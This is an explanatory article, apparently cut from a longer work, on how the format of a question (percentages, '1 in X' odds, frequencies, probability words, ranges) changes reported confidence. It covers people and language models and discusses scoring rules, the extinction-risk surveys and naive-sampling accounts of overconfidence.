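# How the format of a question changes reported confidence, and whether people and AI systems act on the confidence they state

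## What a reported confidence is and what it can be checked against

Confidence elicitation is the practice of asking a person or an AI system how likely something is, or how sure they are of an answer, and treating the reply as a probability. Doctors and weather forecasters use such replies, and surveys of experts use them to estimate risks that nobody can measure directly. Researchers also collect them from large language models (programs such as GPT-4 that generate text) to learn when to trust a model's answers.

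The confidence that a person or model reports depends partly on the elicitation format, which is how the question asks for an answer, including its wording, the scale, the response options, any examples shown, and their order. Reported confidence also often doesn't match how the same person or model acts when something is at stake. Someone may claim to be 90% sure and then turn down a bet that anyone 90% sure ought to take. Both problems raise the question of what the number was meant to describe.

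### Credence, report and choice

Philosophers call a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, a credence. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson gives her credence as about 0.8 that she will go to the gym later in the day and very nearly 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. A credence is a state of mind, while stated confidence is the answer someone gives when asked about it. Giving that answer is a behaviour, and the answer can be careless, polite, rounded or false. Papers on language models call stated confidence "verbal confidence", which is slightly misleading because the term covers numbers such as "80%" as well as phrases such as "fairly sure".

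Making a choice based on a credence is different from reporting it. Bets, decisions and abstentions (declining to answer when that option is open) are nonverbal measures of confidence, because they reveal something about it without stating it. Language models have one more nonverbal measure, the token probability, which is explained at the end of this section.

These things are easy to confuse partly because theorists once deliberately linked them. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that a credence is a disposition to bet, while the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey held, more cautiously, that betting measures credence. In Jackson's account of the betting interpretation, a person's credence in a claim is *n* if they would buy or sell, for *n* units of value, a bet that pays 1 unit if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. For example, someone willing to pay up to $0.80 for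 a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain.

Most philosophers now doubt this neat definition. Jackson recounts the counterexample of a Zen monk who believes that Everest stands across the valley but is indifferent among all outcomes, so no bet interests him. A more everyday case is a person who knows that cockroaches are harmless but leaves the room anyway. Risk aversion or a moral objection to gambling would also keep a person's bets from reflecting their beliefs. *Decision under Conflict*, a 1989 technical report on judgement and choice, went further and called it "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible, to infer beliefs from preferences".

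So a bet that disagrees with a stated confidence does not prove the statement wrong. The statement may misreport the credence, or fear or taste may have influenced the bet. The credence may also have changed in between, since measuring it one way can affect the next measurement. *The samplr package*, which presents software for modelling human judgement, describes how making a choice can bias a person's later estimate, sometimes towards the chosen option and sometimes away from it.

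### Scoring reports against outcomes

When the outcome eventually becomes known, a researcher can compare the stated probabilities with it, without needing to know what anyone privately believed. Two properties matter in this comparison, calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of cases that turn out true at each level. For example, it should rain on 40% of the days given a 40% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate the cases that turn out true from those that do not, regardless of their average level. The following example uses ten invented days and two invented forecasters.

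| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain? | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Anna | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |

Anna's calibration is perfect, because it rained on four of the ten days, but her forecasts are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Ben's numbers are badly off, since it rained every time he gave it a 30% chance. Anyone who noticed that pattern could still use his forecasts to tell every wet day from the dry ones. The same definitions apply to question-answering, where the "event" is that the answer is right.

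The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Over the ten days Anna scores 0.24 and Ben 0.202, so Ben's better discrimination outweighs his poor calibration. Better discrimination does not always lead to a better score. If Ben had said 20% instead of 30% on the wet days, he would still have separated wet days from dry ones perfectly, but his score would have been 0.262, worse than Anna's.

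The squaring looks arbitrary and is not. Suppose a forecaster's credence is *p* and she reports *r*. Her expected penalty, by her own lights, is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest at r = p, because her report has no effect on the second term.

If a forecast is penalized by its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for exaggerating to 0.9. A scoring formula is a proper scoring rule if the best report is always the forecaster's true credence. Some plausible alternatives lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would do best by reporting 1, and anyone who understood the rule would round every belief to 0 or 1.

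The proof assumes a respondent who has a credence and wants only to minimise the expected penalty. A good score is also weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, since Anna could have copied her 40% from a climate table. Keeling and Street (2024) note in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that developers have the same worry, recognising that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person. Scoring also needs outcomes, which rules out many of the forecasts that people most want to check, such as forecasts of human extinction, which nobody could score if they came true.

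### Asking the same thing twice

A reported confidence can be checked for consistency without knowing the outcome. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes a principle that rational theories of choice assume, which is that a person's preferences should not depend on how the options are described (description invariance) or on the method of asking (procedure invariance). The two are hard to separate for probabilities because changing the scale usually rewords the question too, so "procedure invariance" can refer to the whole requirement that logically equivalent ways of asking yield the same answer.

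People give inconsistent answers to equivalent questions about both preferences and probabilities. They will choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. They also give far lower probabilities of human extinction when they answer in the form "1 in ___" than when they answer with a percentage.

A person has at most one credence in a given claim at a given moment, so if two equivalent questions draw answers of 5% and 0.01%, at least one answer misstates that credence, and possibly both do. The disagreement doesn't show which answer to discard. Averaging the two assumes that the errors lie on opposite sides of the person's actual credence, which nobody has established. Both answers could still be accurate if the question itself gave the person information that changed their credence between one version and the next.

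### Why a format might move the answer

That escape route is one of several rival explanations of format effects, and they call for different remedies.

One possibility is that people construct their answer from the response scale. Slovic's scale compatibility hypothesis holds that a feature of the problem gets more weight when it matches the form of the response, as dollar prizes do when the question asks for a price. One reason he gives is that converting from one scale to another takes effort, which adds error and can reduce the influence of the feature being converted. The other is that the response scale draws attention to features that resemble it. The analogous suspicion about probabilities is that the numbers printed on the form supply part of the answer. Whether the format also changes the underlying credence is open to dispute. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that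 changing the response mode changed how people ranked gambles, but they favoured a theory in which the response mode changes how people combine values and subjective probabilities but leaves the values and probabilities themselves unchanged. On that theory, people have a stable credence even though their answers shift, and a researcher with the right model of the process could recover it.

Another explanation is that people interpret the two questions differently. Even when the questions are logically equivalent, readers can reasonably treat the form of a question as a clue to what the asker has in mind. A list of options running from 0.001% to 1%, for example, suggests that informed people consider the event rare. If this explanation is right, respondents are behaving sensibly, and the effect should shrink when researchers explicitly give both groups the same background information.

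The explanation with the most worked-out mathematics is noise. Random error sounds as if it should cancel out, but near the ends of a bounded scale it cannot, because there is more room to err towards the middle. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, model a person who judges how probable an event is by counting remembered episodes that contain it, and who misreads each memory with a small probability *d*. If the error-free estimate is P, the average estimate comes out as

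P + d − 2dP.

With d = 0.05, an event that should get 1% gets about 6% on average, one that should get 99% gets about 94%, and 50% stays the same. If an event is split into *n* exclusive parts, the estimates for the parts add up to (n − 1)d more than the estimate for the whole. The model also predicts that the distortion cancels in some combinations of estimates. For any two events A and B, the sum of the estimates for A and for B, minus the estimates for "A and B" and for "A or B", should average zero, as probability theory requires. In data from two experiments, Costello and Watts found averages very close to zero, even though the individual estimates were biased. If people used unrelated rules of thumb for each judgement, there would be no reason for their errors to cancel in this way.

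Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, reach the same average pattern from a different starting point. In their account, the brain may not store probabilities. It recalls or imagines a few cases and corrects the tally with a mild prior assumption, adding a small constant β to the counts for and against. If someone remembers only one throw at a coconut shy, and it succeeded, then with β = 1 they estimate the chance of success as (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds, rather than as certain. Avoiding extreme estimates is then sensible because the sample is so small.

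The two models make different predictions about how much a person's answers vary when a question is repeated. Costello and Watts's formula gives the same variance for every event, whereas counting from a small sample produces the most variation for probabilities near 0.5. *Noise in Cognition*, a review of work on variability in judgement, describes a task in which people repeatedly estimated the relative frequency of shapes on a screen. Their answers varied most in the middle of the range, and a later study found the same for estimates drawn from memory, which favours the sampling model. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) uses both accounts to analyse the answers of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

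Noise doesn't fully explain format effects, though. Both models place the distortion in memory or imagination, before the respondent answers, so it should affect a percentage question and an odds question about the same event equally. Noise could produce a gap between formats only if some of it entered when people translated a judgement into the numbers the format asks for, or if one format made them think of more cases than another. Costello and Watts allow for this, since they treat misread memories as only one possible source of noise.

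The most radical view is that people had no credence for the question to distort. Slovic opens with a story Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler told about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic sides with the third and extends the claim from preferences to beliefs: people often construct them as they answer. Jackson's example makes this plausible for at least some questions, since nobody already has a credence of 0.648 that the neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. She suggests asking people, after they give a number, whether they looked up a confidence they already had or formed one on the spot. For a coin toss, people plainly have a number to report. For the date of some unprecedented technology, they may have only a vague leaning that fits a wide range of figures, and the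 format of the question then determines which figure they give. Better questions would make such answers more consistent, but the answers still wouldn't report a number people already had in mind.

### What can be read from a language model

With a language model, researchers can look at the machinery that produces the answer. The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score x for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

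pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T).

The software then picks one token at random according to those weights, appends it to the text, and repeats. Each weight is a token probability. If the prompt is "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and the token "True" has a probability of 0.75, a researcher can take 0.75 as a measure of confidence, even though the model's output includes no statement of confidence. A researcher who can't see the probabilities can use the agreement rate instead, by asking the model the same question many times in separate runs. If the question is who directed the film and 95 of 100 answers name David Fincher, the agreement rate is 95%.

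For one-token answers, the agreement rate approaches the token probability as the number of runs grows, provided the software samples from the unaltered distribution, which it often does not. The user chooses the temperature, which is T in the formula. If a model gives two possible answers 70% and 30% at T = 1, the first would come up about 84% of the time at T = 0.5 and about 60% at T = 2, even though the model itself is unchanged. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens before sampling and can force near-perfect agreement. Keeling and Street recommend T = 1 with no cut-off because this best reflects what the model learned in training.

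Even then, they argue, it is unclear whether either figure is a credence, or whether language models have credences at all. They find it plausible that models do, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Credences attach to claims rather than to bits of text, so a researcher has to add together the token probabilities of "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely", which all affirm the same claim. But the model may also assign some probability to "probably" or "perhaps", and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Token probabilities also fail procedure invariance, because two wordings of the same question, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight ...", can give different values for the same answer.

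## Percentages, odds, frequencies and probability words

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the forecasting tournament it presents in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). When asked for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity will go extinct by 2100, the graduates gave a median of 5%. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample saw ten example probabilities and then filled in the blank in a "1 in X" chance. Their median was 1 in 15 million.

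| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The main disagreement within the tournament looks small by comparison. Its experts gave a median of 6% for extinction from any cause, and its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 1%.

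The graduates' relative judgements changed much less than their absolute ones. They put AI-caused extinction at two fifths of the total risk when they answered in percentages, and at half when they filled in X. These fractions compare medians from separate questions, which need not be consistent with each other, so they are weak evidence. But they are consistent with people having some idea how one danger compares with another and very little idea how likely either is.

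### Whether the scale or the examples moved the answer

FRI changed the scale and added a list of examples in the same follow-up survey. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a lifetime risk of death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

In the discussion under FRI's announcement, one reader called the result strong evidence of anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay close to numbers people have just seen or have in mind. On this reading, anchoring also affects answers to the percentage question, which makes people think of numbers from 1 to 99. Another reader suspected that a list of several tiny probabilities would anchor people more than the switch from percentages to odds. The median of 1 in 15 million gives this some support, since it is slightly lower than the figure for the newborn president. Respondents may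 have decided that extinction was a bit less likely than that and written down the next convenient number.

The argument that the scale affects people's answers is based on where they usually see each form. They see percentages for events like elections, where the chances are mostly between 5% and 95%, and "1 in X" for events like lotteries. A 0.1% chance of extinction therefore sounds low, while the equal chance of 1 in 1,000 sounds high. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" will choose a number that sounds right in the form they are using, so the probability they report will depend on the form.

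One commenter proposed an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. One group would see the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and another would see odds for more common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a lifetime risk of dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the extinction estimates stayed low in the first group, the examples would be the more likely cause.

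For policy, it matters more whether experts would shift as much. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but thought it would be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities than the average graduate. A reader agreed, but pointed out that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If switching to odds cut the superforecasters' median by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, the superforecasters would put extinction at 1 in 100,000 and the experts at about 1 in 167,000, so the experts would no longer be the more worried group.

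Some evidence suggests that the participants had settled opinions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives for sharing good arguments, moved neither side much. But a person can hold a firm opinion without having a fixed number in mind. Someone who firmly believes there is "a small but real danger" could still write 1% on one form and 1 in 50,000 on another.

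The percentages might also be too high for reasons that have nothing to do with the scale. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) describes how people have long been known to treat very unlikely events mostly as if they could not happen, but to give them too much weight once asked to think about them. If so, being asked for a probability makes people's estimates higher. The tournament also counted humanity as extinct if about 5,000 people or fewer survived, a loss of 99.99994% of the population. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the same post, guessed that many forecasters had in mind a loss nearer 99% or 99.99%.

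### Experiments with risk ladders

Psychologists had already varied the scale and the examples separately, for more ordinary hazards. In three experiments reported in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), Alexander Persoskie and Julie Downs asked participants to estimate the likelihood of various hazards on different numerical scales, including "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some participants first saw a set of comparison risks or a risk ladder, which ranks familiar dangers by likelihood so that people can judge a new one in context.

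The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and neither the ladder nor the comparison risks weakened this effect. The comparison risks did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but they changed estimates for moderate and likely hazards less. Persoskie and Downs found no sign that seeing the comparisons made people's numbers agree better with their ratings of the same risks on other types of scale.

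So both sides of the argument about extinction may be right. Examples of rare events could have lowered the graduates' answers, and the "1 in X" format could have changed them too. The experiments can't show how much each contributed to the factor of 750,000, because extinction is much stranger to estimate than an everyday hazard. But they are evidence against the idea that respondents will give the same answer on any scale once they have some familiar risks to compare.

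A preference for whole numbers may explain part of the scale effect. People who avoid both zero and decimals can't go below 1% on a percentage form, but they can go down to 1 in 100,000 on an "x in 100,000" scale, and "1 in X" has no lower limit. This can't be the full explanation for the graduates, because at least half of them chose 5% or more when 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% were all available.

In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, readers found a medical risk bigger and more alarming when it was written as "1 in 200" than in an equivalent form with a larger first number. The format can also affect what people plan to do. In examples collected by Pighin and colleagues (2023), more people said they would cancel a hypothetical trip when the chance of infection was "1 in 13" than when it was "10 in 130", and more people preferred to buy a lottery ticket with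 a "1 in 27" chance than one with a 3.7% chance.

If "1 in X" makes any given probability feel larger, people who start from a feeling and look for a number to match it should pick a smaller probability in that format, which is the direction of the FRI result. But this assumes that people turn feelings into numbers the same way they turn numbers into feelings, and the experiments on reading test only the second. They also don't suggest an effect nearly large enough to explain a gap of 750,000.

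### When 50% means "I don't know"

Some people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and a survey that uses a percentage scale then records their answer as a one in two chance. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) noticed a "blip" at 50 in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. They traced it to open-ended questions, which ask for a number from 0 to 100. The blip vanished when respondents had a scale with explicit options instead.

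In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) tested whether people use 50% to mean "don't know". They asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, and then whether the answer was a good estimate or they did not know. People were more likely to say they did not know after answering 50% than after giving any other answer. When people said they did not know, the probabilities they had given, whether or not they were 50%, were also less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists. According to Waters (2021), 16.4% of the participants who estimated their chance of dying in that study gave 50%.

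A minority of that size can badly distort an average. If 84 people out of 100 put a risk at 2% and the other 16 say "fifty-fifty", the mean is 9.7% but the median is still 2%. This is a good reason to report medians, though they don't help if the scale has shifted everyone's answer.

*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reports the largest experiment on this problem, in which 5,366 Dutch respondents answered eighteen questions about death, flu and heart disease. One group typed a number, another clicked on a line from 0% to 100%, and a third clicked on the same line and then refined the answer under a magnifier that enlarged half a percentage point on either side. In the group that typed a number, 31% of answers were exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, compared with 5% on each of the visual scales.

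Those figures exaggerate the benefit of the visual scales, because the software recorded each click to two decimal places and a click at 50.13 did not count as 50%. With all answers rounded to the nearest whole number, the shares were 32% for the open-ended question, 15% for the plain line and 20% for the magnifier. The share of 50% answers alone fell by four percentage points on the plain line and five on the magnifier. Even this probably overstates the improvement, because someone who aims for the middle of a line and hits 52 may mean "fifty-fifty" just as much as someone who types 50.

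It is also unclear how people with no idea of the probability answered on the visual scales. Bruine de Bruin and Carman note that earlier comparisons suggested that people who would have typed 50% to mean "I don't know" pick almost any number when they see a line. Their answers would then be spread across the scale, making it harder to tell that they didn't know. If that added much noise, the answers should have been less strongly related to people's health and behaviour, but they were not. Estimates of the chance of dying were about as strongly related to age and illness in every group, and estimates of the chance of flu were about as strongly related to whether people got vaccinated. Where the groups differed significantly, the relationships were slightly stronger with the visual scales.

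The gain was largest for people who scored low on a numeracy test. Among respondents who typed their answers, low scorers answered 0%, 50% or 100% more often than high scorers, by nine percentage points. With a visual scale, this difference almost disappeared.

In the Dutch experiment, the average probabilities did not differ systematically between the three groups. Everyone gave a percentage, and only the way of entering it changed. The format effect was much milder than in the extinction surveys, where the answers fell sharply overall.

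### Frequencies and diagnostic problems

Frequencies such as "120 out of 1,000" are a common alternative to percentages, but they can make the same risk seem higher. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, showed people in the UK a hypothetical risk of dying from the disease. Those who saw "120 out of 1,000" rated the risk at 43.3 on average, compared with 36.2 for those who saw 12%. They also found the information a little harder to understand, but did not report being significantly more worried. *Frequency or total number* reports that people perceived the risk from COVID-19 as lowest when they saw a proportion such as 0.0001, and highest when they saw the total number of cases.

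Frequencies have a stronger claim in problems where someone has to combine several probabilities. A typical case is a medical test. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, that the test is positive for 90% of those who have it, and that it is also positive for 5% of those who don't. Anyone who wants to know how likely a person with a positive test is to have the disease needs Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

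(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05)

= 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%.

The same problem in natural frequencies starts with an imaginary group of 2,000 people. Of these, 20 have the disease, and 18 of the 20 test positive. Of the 1,980 who do not have it, 99 also test positive. So 18 of the 117 people who test positive have the disease, which is again about 15%.

An easy mistake is to answer 90%, which is the chance of a positive test given the disease, instead of the chance of the disease given a positive test. Counts make this mistake harder to make because they show the 99 false alarms next to the 18 correct results. They also simplify the calculation. The numbers 18 and 99 already take into account how rare the disease is, so the reader only has to add them and divide 18 by the total, 117.

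Frequencies help because each group is part of a larger one. The 18 people who have the disease and test positive are among the 20 who have it, and those 20 are among the 2,000. Replacing "%" with "out of 100" would not have the same effect. If the problem stated that 1 in 100 people have the disease, that 90 out of 100 people with it test positive and that 5 out of 100 people without it do, the reader would have to do the same multiplication as with percentages.

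The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage are the researchers most closely associated with the frequency format. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* cites them to support the broader idea that lay people can express their own beliefs better in frequencies. Its respondents estimated the chance of triggering an avalanche at each official danger level as a percentage, a number of slopes out of 100 or a number of days out of 100.

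Frequency formats help people solve diagnostic problems, but this doesn't establish that they improve probability judgments in general. A diagnostic test problem supplies every number needed and has one right answer, so the only difficulty is the calculation. A forecaster estimating the probability of human extinction doesn't have those numbers. Asking how many out of 1,000 civilisations like ours would die out by 2100 may help some people think about the question, but there is no set of such civilisations to remember or count.

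### Probability words

Many people express probabilities in words instead of percentages or frequencies. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to assess the plan. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) recounts that they privately agreed that the invading exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro's government. In their written advice to the president, they gave only a verbal judgement. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst of the period, called verbal expressions of likelihood "words of estimative probability" and wanted his colleagues to attach agreed numerical ranges to them.

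Forecasters still tend to express probability in words. Lenhardt and colleagues found that 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts in tweets from the US National Weather Service used words. Words take less effort than numbers, and forecasters often doubt that the public can understand percentages. They may also prefer words because a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong. People tend to want numbers when they receive a forecast, but often prefer words when they give one.

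Probability phrases such as "likely" or "remote chance" mean different things to different people, and sometimes to the same person on different occasions. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who were told only that a side effect was "very common" estimated its probability at about 75% on average, while those who read "very common, 40 out of 100" estimated about 54%. Adding the number removed more than half of the error, but readers still overestimated the stated risk.

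The word "common" is probably the cause, since it may raise the estimate even when a number is next to it. In an experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the risks of a cancer treatment, participants overestimated the risks when they saw only a numerical limit, such as "up to 1 in 10", but overestimated them far more when a word such as "common" accompanied the limit.

Some organisations keep probability words but define them as numerical ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses "likely" for probabilities above 66%, "very likely" for those above 90% and "unlikely" for those below 33%. NATO's intelligence doctrine uses "likely" for 60% to 90% and "unlikely" for 10% to 40%. An event with a 5% chance is "unlikely" in an IPCC report but falls outside NATO's range for the word. The IPCC's categories also overlap, so an outcome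 with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", although most people would read "likely" as ending where "very likely" begins.

Publishing the definitions does little to change how people read the words. Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people what probabilities the terms in sentences from IPCC reports referred to. Some participants had no guidance, others could consult the IPCC's table, and a third group saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)". The third group's answers were closest to the official meanings and less bunched towards the middle of the scale. Later studies found that putting the range in the sentence had the same advantage in samples from 24 countries, and with the standard terms that US intelligence agencies use.

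Probability words may be unnecessary when a forecast includes numbers. In one experiment, 1,202 people in Canada and the United States studied NATO's table and then read a fictional intelligence forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast used a word, a word with its range, or the range alone. People who saw a range agreed better with the official meaning than those who saw only the word, distinguished more clearly between low and high probabilities, and were less prone to answer 50%. Those who saw the range alone did as well as those who saw it with the word.

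Readers' scores in such experiments depend partly on how researchers measure agreement. NATO's table defines "even chance" as 40% to 60%. A reader who takes it to mean 45% to 55% scores 50% if the measure is how much of the official range the reader's range covers, but 100% if it is how much of the reader's range falls within the official one. When researchers reanalysed the American data with the second, more lenient measure, agreement rose for every format, but the formats that had done better before still did better.

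Assigning fixed ranges to probability words does not change another of their properties, which the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call directionality. A doctor might say that there is "some chance" that a treatment will work, or that it is "doubtful" that it will. Both could fairly describe a 30% probability, but "some chance" draws attention to the reasons the treatment might succeed and sounds like advice to try it, while "doubtful" draws attention to the reasons it might fail. This is a serious drawback for an intelligence analyst who is supposed to inform a decision without recommending one.

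*Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* cites a study of flu vaccination in which a verbal question about risk appeared to predict behaviour better than a percentage question. Perhaps people act on a rough sense that a danger is large or small, and lose part of that sense when they translate it into a percentage. An answer of "very small" can still help predict who will buy flood insurance, although it can't be used to calculate what the insurance should cost.

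### What numbers add and what they can falsely suggest

In the published version of the paper that tells the Bay of Pigs story, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured the precision lost when forecasters use words instead of numbers. They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics into the kind of coarse categories that verbal terms allow, and the rounded forecasts were less informative.

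In theory, rounding a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities should make them less accurate, because it moves them away from the true chance and so raises the expected Brier penalty. If a forecaster correctly gives an event an 88% chance, her expected penalty is 0.106. If an editor replaces the number with "likely", and a reader takes that as 75%, the midpoint of NATO's range for the word, the penalty rises to 0.123. But if a forecaster's numbers are mostly noise, rounding might do no harm, and could even help by making extreme answers more moderate. Data from real forecasts were needed to show that people's finer distinctions carried information.

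A precise number can still give a false impression of how much evidence supports it. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama's advisers reportedly gave probabilities between 35% and 95% that he was living in the compound at Abbottabad. Obama wondered whether such figures "disguised uncertainty as opposed to actually providing you with more useful information". The range did show that his advisers disagreed, which he might have missed if they had all said "probably". But no single figure could show how much evidence the adviser had, just as a survey answer of 50% doesn't show whether the respondent was making an estimate or had no idea.

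The evidence for precision is also weakest for very low probabilities, such as the extinction estimates. A forecaster who keeps saying 5% about events that practically never happen receives a Brier penalty of only 0.0025 each time. Changing her answer to 1 in 15 million would barely improve her score, so even a large collection of scored forecasts might not show whether people can tell such probabilities apart.

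According to Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, some defenders of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, a government should treat a forecast of 0.000001% for a catastrophe as though it were 0.001%, a thousand times higher. Stan Pinsent, replying to them, thought people were more likely to overstate such small chances than to understate them. They rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001%, so he expected many of them to say 0.001% when they mean something far smaller. The graduates' 5% could be an overstatement of this kind, but their 1 in 15 million could equally be an understatement, if the example of the newborn president lowered it.

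## Ranges, quantiles and lists of outcomes

A single probability can answer a yes-or-no question, but many forecasts concern quantities, such as a price, a date or a country's population. For these, forecasters often give a range and say how sure they are that the true value lies inside it. If someone is well calibrated, nine in ten of their 90% ranges contain the true value. In most experiments, only 30% to 60% of them do.

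People look much less overconfident when the questioner supplies the range. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) gives the example of a client asking a banker about next year's interest rate. The client can ask for the narrowest range that the banker is 90% sure contains the rate (interval production), or name a range and ask how likely the rate is to fall within it (interval evaluation). Both questions concern the same beliefs, so the answers should match if procedure invariance holds.

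### How narrow the ranges are

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) made an early, slightly different comparison. According to Hansson and colleagues, they compared the ranges people produce with their answers to one-sided questions, such as how likely it is that Burma has more than 75 million inhabitants. People are often fairly realistic when they answer one-sided questions. But when they produce ranges that they should be 100% sure of, often only about 40% of the true values fall inside. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a range can be wrong at either end, while a one-sided question has only one boundary.

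Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) varied how people produced a range. A researcher can ask for an 80% range directly, or ask separately for a low number that the truth has a 90% chance of being above and a high number that it has a 90% chance of being below. The second method leaves 10% on each side, so the two numbers also form an 80% range. Mandelkern cites a study that used both methods, in which the ranges contained the true value 39% of the time with one question and 57% with two, still well below 80%. Soll and Klayman suggested that people think of more evidence when they consider each end separately.

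Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, tested whether people believed their own ranges. Participants gave 90% ranges for facts such as the birth years of Newton and Mozart, then estimated how often such ranges would be right. Some estimated 50% or less, and the actual hit rates were lower still. So much of the apparent overconfidence came from the "90%" in the question, which the participants did not endorse.

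The ranges also stayed about equally wide whether the instructions called for high or low confidence. Someone whose ranges contain the truth 45% of the time under either instruction looks overconfident by 45 percentage points when asked for 90% confidence, but by only 5 points when asked for 50%. Teigen and Jørgensen concluded that the width of a range and a person's confidence in it depend on different things, and that researchers can't treat them as equivalent ways of expressing uncertainty.

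### Naive sampling

Hansson and colleagues think the difference between producing and evaluating ranges could arise even if people's memories are unbiased. Suppose someone doesn't know the population of Burma. They recall that Burma is in Asia, so they use other Asian countries as a comparison group and remember the populations of, say, four of them. They then naively assume that those four show how populations vary across the whole group, making no allowance for the small sample.

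Their next step depends on the question. If they are asked whether Burma has between 25 and 60 million people, they count how many of the four remembered countries fall in that range, and if one does, they say 25%. If they are asked for a 50% range, they choose limits that exclude the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the remembered values. If they are asked for a range they are certain of, they go from the smallest of the four values to the largest.

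The full span is much too narrow. If Burma is a typical member of the group, it is equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or fifth when all five countries are ranked by population. It falls outside the span only if it comes first or last, so the chance that it falls inside is 3 in 5. With *n* remembered cases, the chance is

(n − 1)/(n + 1).

Someone who recalls four cases and gives their full span as a 90% range will be right only 60% of the time. They would need to recall 19 cases for the span to be right 90% of the time.

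Narrower ranges also contain too few of the group's values, for the same reasons. A few remembered values usually lie closer together than the values in the whole group, and their centre is usually a little too high or too low. Hansson and colleagues calculate that a 50% range based on four cases from a bell-shaped distribution would contain 39% of the group if its centre were right, and about 34% once they allow for errors in the centre.

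Evaluating a given range doesn't have this problem. Suppose that 60% of Asian countries fall inside a range that someone else has chosen. A person who remembers four countries may find that only one falls inside, or that all four do, but the average over many such people is 2.4 out of four, or 60%, because their errors go in both directions and cancel out. Errors in a produced range don't cancel. The person has fitted the range to the cases they remember, so its centre may be too high or too low, and either error makes the range miss more of the other cases.

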